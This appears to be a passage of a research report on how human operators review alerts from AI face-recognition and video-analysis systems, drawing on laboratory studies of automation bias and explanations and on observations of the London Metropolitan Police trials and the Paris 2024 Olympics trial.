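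Searching a large database makes the human task harder because it turns up more lookalikes. In an earlier experiment with line-ups of ten faces, people were wrong 30% of the time, compared with more than half of the time in White and colleagues' experiment. Part of the difference comes from the time between photographs, which averaged almost ten years for adults. But participants also made many errors on lists that did not include the applicant, which White and colleagues attribute to how closely the software's candidates resembled the applicant. Operators who check watchlist alerts have the same problem, because a stranger triggers a false alert only by resembling someone on the list.

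A street operator compares two faces instead of nine, and the person is often nearby. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested a situation closer to this. Passport officers working without software compared photographs with people standing in front of them, and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. An engagement officer in Western Australia makes much the same comparison, but can also ask the person for a name.

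### A verdict beside the faces

Every face alert comes with a verdict that two images show the same person. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how such a verdict affects people's judgement. They gave 376 volunteers a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed either to a computer or to another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest.

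| Label | False matches accepted | True matches accepted | *d*′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to see a difference from their readiness to answer "same". If *H* is the share of true matches that people accept and *F* the share of false matches that they accept, then

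*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A higher *d*′ means people are better at telling true matches from false ones. A lower criterion means they need less similarity before they answer "same". The differences in *d*′ were within the margin of error, so volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well with either label. But the criterion clearly differed between the labels, as "same person" made volunteers readier to accept a match, whether true or false.

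This result helps explain why labels mislead people. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had found that accuracy fell on wrongly labelled pairs, and they suggested that labels might draw attention away from the faces. If that were the cause, *d*′ should have fallen, and a designer could fix the problem by making the faces larger or the label less prominent. A shift in the criterion is harder to fix through layout, because people still let the label influence their answer after looking carefully at both faces.

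Labels shifted volunteers' answers as much when they were said to come from a person as when they were said to come from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than a computer's. In Western Australia, an engagement officer who knows that the operator has already confirmed an alert may be more likely to accept it, so this second check may add less protection than an independent one would.

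Later studies found effects in the same direction. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people rely more on the algorithm when masks hide part of the face. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports the same when people have to hurry. Operators reviewing street camera alerts often face both conditions, because the face is partly hidden and the person is walking away.

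### Operators who correct the wrong cases

Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments in which participants matched faces with help from a system based on a real neural network. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. Most participants did better with the system than without it, but on average they did far worse than the system would have done alone. They missed its errors and also overturned many of its correct decisions, even though the researchers had told them exactly how accurate it was.

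Human accuracy also followed the network's similarity values, so people and software tended to struggle with the same pairs. Operators are a weak safeguard against mistakes they would have made themselves. Howard and colleagues suggest developing algorithms whose errors are easier for people to spot, which might help operators more than better explanations of errors that look convincing. The real network made no errors on the test pairs in the five experiments, so Carragher and Hancock created errors by reversing its decisions on the pairs closest to its threshold. This is a weakness because genuine errors may look different.

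Mueller and colleagues used the software's real output. They tested Londoners on 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which showed different people, and told them that the software was more than 99.9% accurate. Participants rated each pair first without the software's output and then with it. The software made no mistakes on these pairs, but no participant matched its perfect score, even after seeing its output.

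One group of 54 people saw the software's similarity score and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict shifted towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. This gives some support to the Western Australian practice of showing the score. However, the researchers had rescaled the scores so that the threshold fell at 0.5 and explained the scale beforehand, so an unexplained raw score might not work as well. Carragher and Hancock found no extra benefit from showing a score alongside the verdict, but their participants could answer only "same" or "different", which would have hidden a change in confidence.

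Rare mistakes are also easier to miss. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people overlooked 25% of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. In Western Australia, about 3% of alerts were false. Most of the other face experiments used equal numbers of matches and mismatches, so they probably underestimate how many false alerts a real operator would accept.

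All of these experiments gave participants a verdict, a score or a list of candidates, and none added a heat map to the faces. They show how strongly a verdict alone affects an operator. Evidence about the effect of explanations has to come from other tasks, of which searching video is the closest to surveillance.

### Explanations for video searches

In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) tested software that answers questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. They recruited 160 online workers and gave each one 20 yes/no questions, of which the software answered 16 correctly. Participants could watch the video, and after each answer they learned whether they had been right.

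The explanation marked the relevant parts of the video under the progress bar, and participants could click on one to jump to it. It also showed scores for each action, object and location, and the three most likely combinations. The researchers compared four versions of the task. One had no AI, one showed only the AI's answer, and one showed the answer with its explanation. The fourth showed the same answers with explanations taken from other questions, so the marked parts and scores were irrelevant.

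Participants with accurate explanations were faster and made significantly fewer errors than those who saw only the AI's answer. The answer alone did not significantly improve performance compared with having no AI. Participants with inaccurate explanations made more errors than those with no explanation, and also answered faster.

These participants agreed with the AI less often than any other group, so their speed doesn't seem to reflect automation bias. They rejected correct answers because the explanations made no sense. The same reaction would make surveillance operators dismiss real incidents. However, these explanations were obviously irrelevant to the question. A plausible but false explanation, such as a heat map that doesn't depend on the model, might instead cause overreliance.

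Nourani and colleagues conclude that accurate explanations helped people identify the system's errors. The evidence for that is indirect, because their error measure averages over all 20 questions, including the 16 that the system answered correctly. Participants with accurate explanations also agreed with the system most often, so at least part of the improvement could have come from accepting more of its correct answers. The explanations didn't help people predict what the system would answer for new videos. They seem to have helped with individual cases without teaching users how the system behaved.

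How much this overlay would help a camera operator depends on the length of the footage. The cooking videos typically lasted about two minutes, so a marked segment saved time. The Charlotte system already cuts each event down to a clip of 5 to 10 seconds, which leaves little to search. Operators reviewing behaviour alerts also have to judge intentions, which are less obvious than whether a person cut an orange.

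### Results when the system is wrong

An average over all cases can hide what happens to mistakes. Write *p* for the share of the system's outputs that are right. Suppose an overlay raises people's accuracy by *g* points on those outputs and lowers it by *h* points on the wrong ones. Then

change in overall accuracy = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

With Western Australia's 283 correct alerts and 9 false ones, an overlay that raised operators' accuracy on correct alerts by one point could lower it on false alerts by as much as 31 points without reducing overall accuracy. A trial has to report accuracy on correct and false alerts separately to show whether an overlay helps people catch mistakes.

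In an experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers judged whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. A second AI system searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the second system was unsure and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time. The researchers ran ten versions of the task, varying how much of the second system's output participants could see. Each version had different participants, about 72 on average.

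| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

The full display raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, so it did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Adding the confidence level did not prevent the harm. Showing the evidence alone helped less but caused no measurable harm. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong, but that gain may be due to chance, and with only about 110 such sentences, the study could also have missed a small harm.

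The task differs from alert review because Jain and colleagues could hide the AI's verdict, whereas an operator knows that the software has flagged every case in the queue. Even an alert that shows only two faces, with no score or heat map, implies that they match. Operators would therefore be closer to the participants who saw a verdict than to those who saw only evidence.

The benefit also disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of workers, accuracy without help on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence made it worse. A short trial of a new overlay may therefore overstate its value to experienced operators. But years of work didn't make passport staff better at matching faces, so help with faces might stay useful longer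 than help with checking facts.

A newer study with a wider range of tasks found even less sign that people catch mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, with more than 420 people on nine sets of questions, which covered factual knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. Excluding one set that was too easy for the model, it answered 68.9% of questions correctly, against 49.9% for the majority answer of its human reviewers. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which limits how much any review could have added, even if the reviewers had always known when to override the model.

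In one experiment, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. People gained mostly by accepting good advice. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when they were wrong.

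Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people only those for which the model's confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve the detection of deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation and not whether somebody was deceiving. A behaviour overlay could have the same problem. It might correctly show that a shopper picked up a bottle and opened a bag, but the operator would still have to decide whether the shopper meant to steal the bottle.

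### Whether people read explanations

An overlay can't help an operator who ignores it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, an online experiment in which participants predicted which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some received no explanation, while others saw the importance of each feature as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a text.

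To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. Spillner and colleagues concede that they designed the test badly. The instruction came with the easiest case, which everyone had already answered correctly, and the AI agreed with them, so participants had little reason to read further.

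In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation, which again suggests brief reading. But final choices made in under two seconds were correct more often (75.1%) than those that took more than 20 seconds (66.8%). The quick decisions may have been easier. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before participants saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterward, close to the AI's own accuracy of 73%.

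The researchers then estimated what affected how long people took. Compared with no explanation, highlighting almost doubled the time, a bar chart roughly tripled it and a written explanation quadrupled it. When the AI agreed with the participant's first choice, the time fell by almost half. Participants gave up a choice that the AI had supported in only 0.68% of cases.

That last figure matters for face alerts because a false match that reaches an operator often involves a real resemblance, so the operator's first impression may agree with the software. People in this experiment paid the least attention to explanations when they already agreed with the software. Operators are more likely to read an overlay carefully when they already doubt the alert, but the overlay is less useful to them then.

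### Explanations that make checking easier

An operator with a long queue has good reason to ignore a bar chart explaining an alert if studying it takes longer than checking the case directly. Jain and colleagues cite experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and Buçinca and colleagues (2021) for the view that overreliance often results from weighing effort against benefit in this way. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when explanations made the AI's answer easy to check. Fok and Weld argue similarly that explanations help when they let a person verify the answer.

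Their position fits several of the results. Participants can go straight to the relevant moment in a cooking video when the segment is marked, and they can confirm a claim in a few seconds with a quotation from a website. The SHAP values in the fraud trials provided no such quick check, and most other explanation software probably didn't either. Hoffman analyzed 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021 and judged most of their explanations to be shallow, according to Afroogh and colleagues.

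But the evidence in the DeepMind study clearly helped people only when the AI was right. If they had used it to verify the AI's answers, it should also have helped them reject the wrong ones. One possible reason is that the same system chose the evidence and gave the verdict. If the system missed a page that contradicted its conclusion, the participant wouldn't see that page either. An explanation that makes a case easier to check can therefore lead people to think an incomplete check is enough.

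Alerts usually indicate that something is present, which is easier to check than an absence. A participant has to watch the whole video to confirm that nobody cut an orange, but an operator checking a weapon alert only has to look at the object inside a box and see whether it is a gun or a phone. The box makes the alert quick to check even though it reveals little about how the model works.

A record of a scar or tattoo would be much more useful for catching the system's mistakes than a heat map over a face, because it would give the operator something new to compare. For behaviour alerts, the equivalent might be footage from the minutes before and after the clip, which could show that a flagged shopper went on to pay.

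### Making operators judge first

Cognitive forcing designs are meant to make people think before they accept an AI's verdict. One such design withholds the AI's output until the user has recorded a judgement. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues compared three cognitive forcing designs with ordinary explanations. According to Spillner and colleagues, the designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but participants liked them less. Spillner and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people who judged first agreed with the AI less often. In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, judging first improved the combined performance of people and AI.

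Agreeing with the AI less often is an improvement only if the outputs people reject are wrong. The therapists and students who rated stroke patients' movements also made their own judgments before seeing the AI's output, and a wrong output still made them less accurate. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, participants rated every pair before they saw the software's output, but they still overrode some of its correct answers.

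Recent results for such interventions are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. The interventions had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. In twenty studies, people could make a first judgement before seeing the advice, so this sequence is evidently not enough by itself. Twenty studies also relied on novices. The counts combine very different interventions and tasks, so they are a poor estimate of what any one design would achieve.

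For face alerts, operators can make a truly independent first judgement only if they do not know that the software has found a match. A police force could hide this by mixing alerts with pairs of faces that it knows do not match. The added pairs would also make mismatches more common, which should help operators notice them. White and colleagues propose a similar method for passport checks, inserting known matches into candidate lists to measure how many errors staff make.

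Adding test pairs could create considerable extra work. Suppose 3 of every 100 alerts are false. The force would need to add about 8 test pairs per 100 alerts to raise false matches to 10% of the queue. Raising them to half, as in most laboratory tests, would take 94 and nearly double the operators' work. Test pairs would also leave operators with less attention for people walking past the camera, and a more suspicious operator would probably dismiss more true alerts.

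A force could instead use an arrangement described by Howard and colleagues, in which an examiner decides without seeing the algorithm's result and a third party combines the two. They cite earlier work in which this way of combining results improved accuracy. The arrangement suits an investigation that can wait for days or weeks, but it is much harder to manage at a cordon, where officers have seconds to decide.

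### Removing or balancing the verdict

Showing only part of the AI's output is simpler, but it can reduce accuracy. In the DeepMind study, participants who saw evidence without reasoning or a verdict avoided the harm from wrong verdicts, but when the AI was right, their accuracy was about seven points lower than with the full display. An organisation that cares mainly about missed incidents might prefer the full display, while a person whom the software has wrongly matched would prefer the partial one.

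A dashboard can also present a case for each answer. Jain and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which contrasting explanations reduced overreliance but made people reject correct advice more often. In their own experiment, one version showed a case for "accurate" beside a case for "inaccurate". Participants who saw it did about as well as those without help, whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong. For a pair of faces, the closest equivalent would be maps of similar and dissimilar regions. These might make operators more careful about a match, but the results give little reason to expect operators to get better at recognising false matches.

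### Choosing and training operators

Some of the largest differences in these experiments were between people. Facial examiners scored about 20 points more than other passport staff on the same task, with the same software and time limit. White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing how well they match faces, which would cost little. They also cite studies in which feedback and working in groups improved accuracy. On a live system, feedback would require someone to establish the true identity of the person in each alert, including alerts that operators dismissed.

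Operators selected for their skill at matching faces may also use software better. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), people who were good at matching faces on their own tended to perform best with an algorithm's help. All participants were novices, so the result may not hold for professionals. Participants also trusted automation more after using the system. If that trust keeps growing over months of mostly correct alerts, even a well-chosen operator may become less likely to question them.

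## Observation of live surveillance systems

Observers have watched operators review alerts from live surveillance systems in London and at the Paris 2024 Olympics. This work differs from laboratory tests, where the faces stay on the screen and the researchers know the right answers. On a live system, the person may walk out of reach while the operator decides, and nobody may ever learn whether a dismissed alert was true. Neither system explained its alerts, so the observations can't show whether a heat map or a counterfactual would have helped, but they do show how much operators could find out and prevent without such explanations.

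### Face recognition trials in London

London's Metropolitan Police held ten trials of live face recognition between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six from the control room and the street, and describe them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*.

The software raised an alert when a passer-by's face scored at least 0.55 for similarity to a watchlist photograph. An operator in the control room, usually with at least one colleague, compared the two images and decided whether they probably showed the same person. If the operator accepted the match, they radioed a description to nearby officers, who looked for the person and asked for proof of identity.

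The six trials produced 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray could analyse. Operators rejected 16 and accepted 26. Officers stopped 22 of the 26 people in the accepted alerts and lost the other four in the crowd. Identity checks confirmed eight of the 22 matches and disproved 14.

Confirmed matches therefore make up 19% of the alerts. The software's true precision may have been higher, because nobody checked the 16 people whose alerts operators rejected or the four people officers lost. Operators accepted at least 14 false alerts, but the lack of checks also means that the number of genuine matches they rejected is unknown. The control room rejected at least one, which was discovered only because officers on the street stopped the person anyway.

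Operators became more willing to reject alerts. In the first two trials, in Stratford, they accepted all five alerts, and all five were wrong. They first rejected an alert midway through the third trial, when the software matched a passer-by with a photograph of a much older woman. Over the four later trials, in Soho and Romford, they rejected 16 of 37 alerts. Briefings may have made operators slower to start rejecting alerts. Senior staff always told officers not to treat an alert as proof of identity, but at a briefing in June 2018 one also called the technology "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

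Fussey and Murray list the similarity scores for alerts in Soho and Romford. All nine alerts that identity checks disproved scored 0.60 or less, while six of the eight correct ones scored 0.61 or more. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented nine mistaken stops and lost two genuine matches. A threshold chosen after the event looks better than it will perform, and 17 alerts is a small sample. Still, operators who knew the scores of earlier false alerts would have had a reason to hesitate over a score of 0.57. The fraud analysts in the 2022 trial asked for a similar record of past accuracy.

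Some alerts identified people correctly when there was no longer a valid reason to stop them. One person in Romford matched a watchlist photograph with a score of 0.69, but the courts had already dealt with the case and the police no longer wanted them. A heat map over the face could only have confirmed the match, while the operator needed to know that the watchlist entry was out of date. The same person set off a second alert just over an hour later because the entry had stayed on the list after the first stop. Officers took no action this time.

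### How street officers bypassed the control room

The time an operator had to review an alert depended on where the street officers stood. In Stratford they stood beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a matched person would walk past the officers within seconds of the alert. If the officers had stood further away, the operator would have had longer to decide, but the officers would have lost more people in the crowd.

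Equipment failures further shortened the time operators had to decide. During one Soho trial, the radio and the tablets both failed, so an operator made a very quick decision and ran after the person himself. The match was wrong, and a later review found important differences between the two images.

To save time, operators sometimes radioed a description while they were still comparing the faces. In every such case that Fussey and Murray observed, officers tried to stop the person, even when the control room later rejected the match. During the last trial, the control room also adopted a policy of intervening whenever its members disagreed. Fussey and Murray call this a presumption to intervene.

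Acting early was sometimes correct. In Soho, one operator was close to rejecting a match because the two faces seemed to differ in age, but a colleague had already left to stop the person, who turned out to be on the watchlist. It was the only match that an identity check confirmed that day. Waiting for the operator's decision would have been a mistake in this case, but officers who acted on every alert would mostly have stopped the wrong people.

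In Romford, street officers carried phone-sized devices that received each alert at the same moment as the control room. The devices also showed possible matches below the score threshold, which the control room's system filtered out. The police intended this as a second check on the operator's decision, but street officers never refused a stop that the control room had requested, and they often went ahead with one it had decided against. On at least five occasions in the last trial, they made the decisive choice to stop someone. Two of the matches were correct and three were wrong.

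A second check reduces mistaken stops only if both people must accept the match. In the label experiment, volunteers who saw the label "same person" accepted 25% of false matches and 72% of true ones. If a control-room operator and a street officer each accepted matches at those rates and decided independently, both would accept about 6% of false matches and 52% of true ones.

| Rule | False matches that lead to a stop | True matches that lead to a stop |
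|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 25% | 72% |
| Both must agree | 6% | 52% |
| Either can order a stop | 44% | 92% |

The Romford arrangement worked like the last row. This arrangement finds more wanted people, which may be why officers used it, but the second check adds its own mistakes to those of the first. Real reviewers also influence each other and find the same faces difficult, so the differences between the rows would be smaller in practice.

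One of the three wrong matches involved a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists to a side street. The control room operator had enough information to see the mistake and judged the match not credible, but officers had already stopped the boy.

### The Metropolitan Police's later figures

The Metropolitan Police now reports far fewer errors. According to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force's cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced ten false alerts. Officers made 962 arrests, none of them on a false alert. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives the number of deployments and alerts, which allows a comparison with the trials.

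| | Six trials, 2018–19 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 42 | 2,077 |
| Alerts per deployment | 7 | about 10 |
| Known false alerts | 14 | 10 |
| People stopped after a false alert | 14 | 6 |

The Metropolitan Police gives its error rate as 0.0003% of faces scanned. Its precision was about 99.5%, slightly higher than in Western Australia. SE Londoner, using deployment records, reports that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, which the force published later, after its High Court victory in 2026, reports 12 false alerts for the previous year.

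This improvement could come from better software, a higher threshold, clearer watchlist photographs, or a watchlist with more people who pass the cameras. Annual totals do not separate these causes, though the Soho and Romford scores suggest that the threshold alone can matter a great deal.

Operators now rarely see false alerts. Those in the 2018 control room learned to reject matches because they saw so many bad ones. In the recent figures, there was one false alert per 20 deployments, so an operator could go months without seeing one.

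Officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged, and the Metropolitan Police says they spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. This is better evidence that overrides work than the nine cases in Western Australia, where officers questioned the person every time. But the Metropolitan Police does not say whether operators dismissed the four alerts or officers failed to find the person, as happened four times in the trials.

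Some mistaken stops have lasted longer. Officers held Shaun Thompson, who later took the force to court, for 30 minutes, according to SE Londoner. He showed them several identity documents, but they demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. Thompson's account suggests that some officers trusted the alert more than his documents.

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. The force said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If errors were equally likely for everyone, chance would produce eight or more such cases out of ten about 5% of the time if half of the people scanned were black, and about 1% of the time if 40% were.

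Police totals also leave out people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed and genuine matches that an operator wrongly dismissed. Without a dependable record of who the dismissed people were, an operator who rejects too many alerts looks the same as one who rejects only false alerts. Arrests cannot replace that record. Fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest, partly because the watchlist includes people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop only to check that they are obeying court orders.

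Facewatch, a company that supplies face recognition to shops, also uses human reviewers and claims an accuracy of 99.98%. The meaning of that figure depends on whether it is a share of alerts or of faces scanned, and on whether the company counts errors before or after human review. Only a comparison of errors before and after review would show how many of the software's mistakes the reviewers catch.

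### Alerts without reasons at the Paris Olympics

France's parliament authorised a trial of AI video analysis at sporting, recreational and cultural events until 31 March 2025. The law prohibited face recognition, and the software was meant to detect eight types of event, including people in forbidden areas, dense crowds, abandoned objects, weapons and fires. The Paris police, the railway company SNCF, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, used software from Wintics. The city of Cannes used a system from another company, Videtics.

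*Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025) is the official evaluation and covers about 30 events, 70 places and 800 cameras. Most of its figures come from the organisations that used the software, which also had representatives on the committee.

An alert showed the operator the type of event, the camera and the time, but did not mark the part of the image that had triggered it. The software had this information because it outlined people and objects to analyse them, and staff could see what it had detected while setting up the cameras. During live use, SNCF's system deleted the outlines immediately and passed on only the alert. Operators had to search the image for the cause, and sometimes check neighbouring cameras too.

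RATP would have liked the software to mark the cause of each alert, but SNCF preferred operators to analyse the image without being influenced. In the laboratory, a verdict shown beside two faces changed people's answers, which gives SNCF's concern some support. But SNCF's operators already received a verdict, such as "abandoned object", and then had to search the image for something that fitted it. Leaving the cause unmarked did not make their judgement independent, and it made alerts slower to check. The Comité d’évaluation thought that marking the cause could have helped operators understand mistaken alerts.

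Operators gave mixed accounts. One at SNCF said that false alerts did not bother him and that he always understood what had caused them. The committee notes elsewhere that the cause was not always easy to find.

An outline would let operators recognise some of the software's errors at a glance. The software sometimes reported a person on the tracks who was standing on the platform, because the person's head and shoulders overlapped the tracks in the flat image. It also mistook shadows, reflections, moving branches and insects for intruders. An outline would help much less when the software flagged a suitcase whose owner was standing just outside the picture. Operators need a second camera to check that kind of alert, and SNCF's staff had access to 11,000 cameras.

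### Correct alerts that nobody needed

The results varied widely with the type of event. The table shows the organisations' own counts for the Olympic period.

| Organisation and type of event | Alerts | Correct | Worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, person in a forbidden area | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 |
| RATP, dense crowd | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 |
| RATP, abandoned object | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 |
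| SNCF, abandoned object | 270 | 102 (38%) | 21 |

Paris police figures for dense-crowd detection at the Paralympics were similar, with 42 false alerts out of 401. Fire detection did badly because the software reacted to car headlights, flashing emergency lights and illuminated signs. Fall detection was so poor that the police dropped it before live use. In Cannes, the software once mistook the pavement for a person on the ground.

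The last column shows why an operator's task was harder than the precision figures suggest. The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes technical errors, in which the software misreads the image, from alerts that are technically correct but useless. An alert about a maintenance worker on the tracks counts as correct because the worker is a person in a forbidden area, but the operator still has to dismiss it. Of SNCF's 102 correctly detected objects, 81 were cleaning equipment. Fewer than one in 100 of RATP's correct alerts reached its security control centre.

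A maintenance schedule could have shown the operator which people on the tracks were maintenance workers, which an attribution could not. Software with access to that schedule could have withheld the alert or shown the schedule entry beside the image.

Whether an alert counted as correct or false depended partly on definitions, which each organisation set for itself. If a bag stands alone for a minute while its owner waits out of view, one organisation might count the alert as correct and another as false. SNCF treated objects with visible contents, such as a bucket, as irrelevant, and opaque bags as worth checking. The difference between SNCF's 38% and RATP's 22% therefore reflects their counting rules as well as their software.

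Missed events were even harder to count, because someone would have had to watch all the footage. The committee repeatedly asked for checks on a sample, but the organisations did only a few. On a visit to the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne, members learned that the software had detected two police patrols in a closed area. Nobody had checked whether it had missed any others. After the committee asked, the police confirmed that there had been only two. Members would also have liked staff to stage events, for example by leaving a bag on a platform, as an easy way to measure how many the software missed.

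Some good results came from settings that suppressed alerts. RATP set the speed threshold for a "crowd movement" so high that the software raised no such alert during the Games. This spared operators false alarms, but it also left no crowd-movement alerts for them to override or for the evaluators to judge.

### An alert every 30 seconds

In Cannes, by contrast, the settings produced too many alerts for the officers to review. During the film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, an average of one every 30 seconds, day and night. One police officer was on duty at a time. The officers dealt with 25,639 alerts and never reached the other 11,555, almost a third. None of the alerts they reviewed required anyone to go to the scene.

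At that rate, an explanation that took 20 seconds to read would have taken most of the time an officer had for each alert. The explanation might have helped the supplier find out what was wrong with the settings, but the officer needed fewer alerts.

Staff reported that the city got fewer false alerts at its later events, but the Comité d’évaluation gives no count for them. Before those events, staff chose fixed cameras that were mounted lower, the supplier adjusted the software, and together they raised the alert threshold. Police officers also got an on-screen log and a telephone contact at the supplier. According to the Comité, officers who had been discouraged after the festival were satisfied by the end of the year, although many alerts were still wrong.

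Officers complained about a pattern of bad alerts, and the people who controlled the cameras and settings responded. This is one of the clearest examples of people successfully contesting a live system. The improvement came from these complaints rather than from officers dismissing individual alerts, because the software did not learn from dismissals and the law did not allow the organisations to collect footage for training.

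Elsewhere, operators had less influence. SNCF's staff could switch off analysis on a camera that kept raising false alerts, or redraw the area it covered, only when a representative of the Interior Ministry was present. Even an operator who knew exactly why a camera was wrong might have to dismiss the same alert all evening. RATP kept a register of malfunctions and discussed them with Wintics each time the company adjusted the settings, but complained that the ministry was an intermediary between them. Wintics could install only some of its improvements before the Games.

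Organisation within the control room mattered too. At RATP, two people checked each doubtful alert together. They could replay the last 24 hours of footage, and they consulted the security control centre before anyone went to the scene. RATP says it halved the time between an alert and a response. Police operators had to work with three interfaces and type their decisions into a spreadsheet. New alerts made no sound, so somebody had to watch the screen constantly. Software training lasted about an hour at RATP and two hours for the Paris police.

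Most staff still liked the system. Five of SNCF's six video operators wanted the trials to continue, and RATP's staff were strongly in favour. A Paris police officer was less enthusiastic, calling the technology "perhaps the future, not the present". SNCF's operators had all volunteered, and the fraud trials showed that people can like a tool that does not improve their decisions. Many requests were for the system to detect more, including fights, vandalism and street vendors, and fewer were for ways to recognise a mistake.

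Few alerts led anyone to act. The Paris police credited the software with one intervention, and SNCF credited it with seven. An exceptional number of officers were on the streets, so somebody was usually close enough to notice a problem without the software. Only one SNCF alert led to an official report of an offence, against a person who had entered a closed tunnel. The report named the operator who saw the offence on camera but did not mention the software, because SNCF reasoned that a human had made the detection. A reader of such a report would not know that an alert had started the process, and so would have no reason to ask how reliable the alert was.

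The French senators Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) reviewed the trial in *Rapport d’information* a month after the committee reported. They concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They recommended a longer trial in which users would have more freedom to choose and adjust the software. They also argued that the number of interventions is not the only measure of success, because an alert can be useful even when the operator checks the scene and decides that nothing is wrong.

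That is a fair point about alerts, but it makes it more important to measure operators' decisions well. If the system mainly leads operators to look at alerts and dismiss them, an evaluation has to find out how often the dismissals are right. The Paris trial checked this only occasionally. A longer trial could check it with staged events and a second review of a random sample of dismissed alerts. It could also show the outlines to half of the operators to settle the disagreement between RATP and SNCF.

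### Weapon alerts and cancelled responses

Only Cannes tested weapon detection. Wintics did not offer it because it considered its software not good enough. During the festival, the Videtics system raised many false alerts for outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, and missed some of the guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. Later, with the cameras lower and the settings adjusted, it detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol but still flagged bag straps and pushchairs as guns, according to the Comité d’évaluation.

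After one weapon alert, officers went to a fairground beside the Christmas market and found a blunt katana that somebody had won as a prize. The software had detected a weapon-shaped object, and the operator could not tell from the image whether it was dangerous. Sending officers was a reasonable way to find out. A box around the object would have saved the operator from searching the crowd for it, but would not have shown whether the sword was sharp.

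A police visit carries more risk when the officers expect a gun. In October 2025, an AI system at a school in Baltimore County, in the United States, flagged a crisp packet as a gun. Human reviewers reportedly cancelled the alert, but police still came. If that account is accurate, the reviewers had recognised the mistake, so a clearer explanation on their screen would not have kept the police from coming.

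In both this case and the London schoolboy's, reviewers reached the right conclusion about the image, but others were already acting on the original alert or went on to do so. An organisation can prevent this by withholding alerts from responders until a reviewer confirms them, but the review would then delay the response to a real gunman. If it sends alerts immediately, it needs a way to send a cancellation to everyone who received the alert, and a rule that they stop when they receive it.

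## Audits and case records of human review

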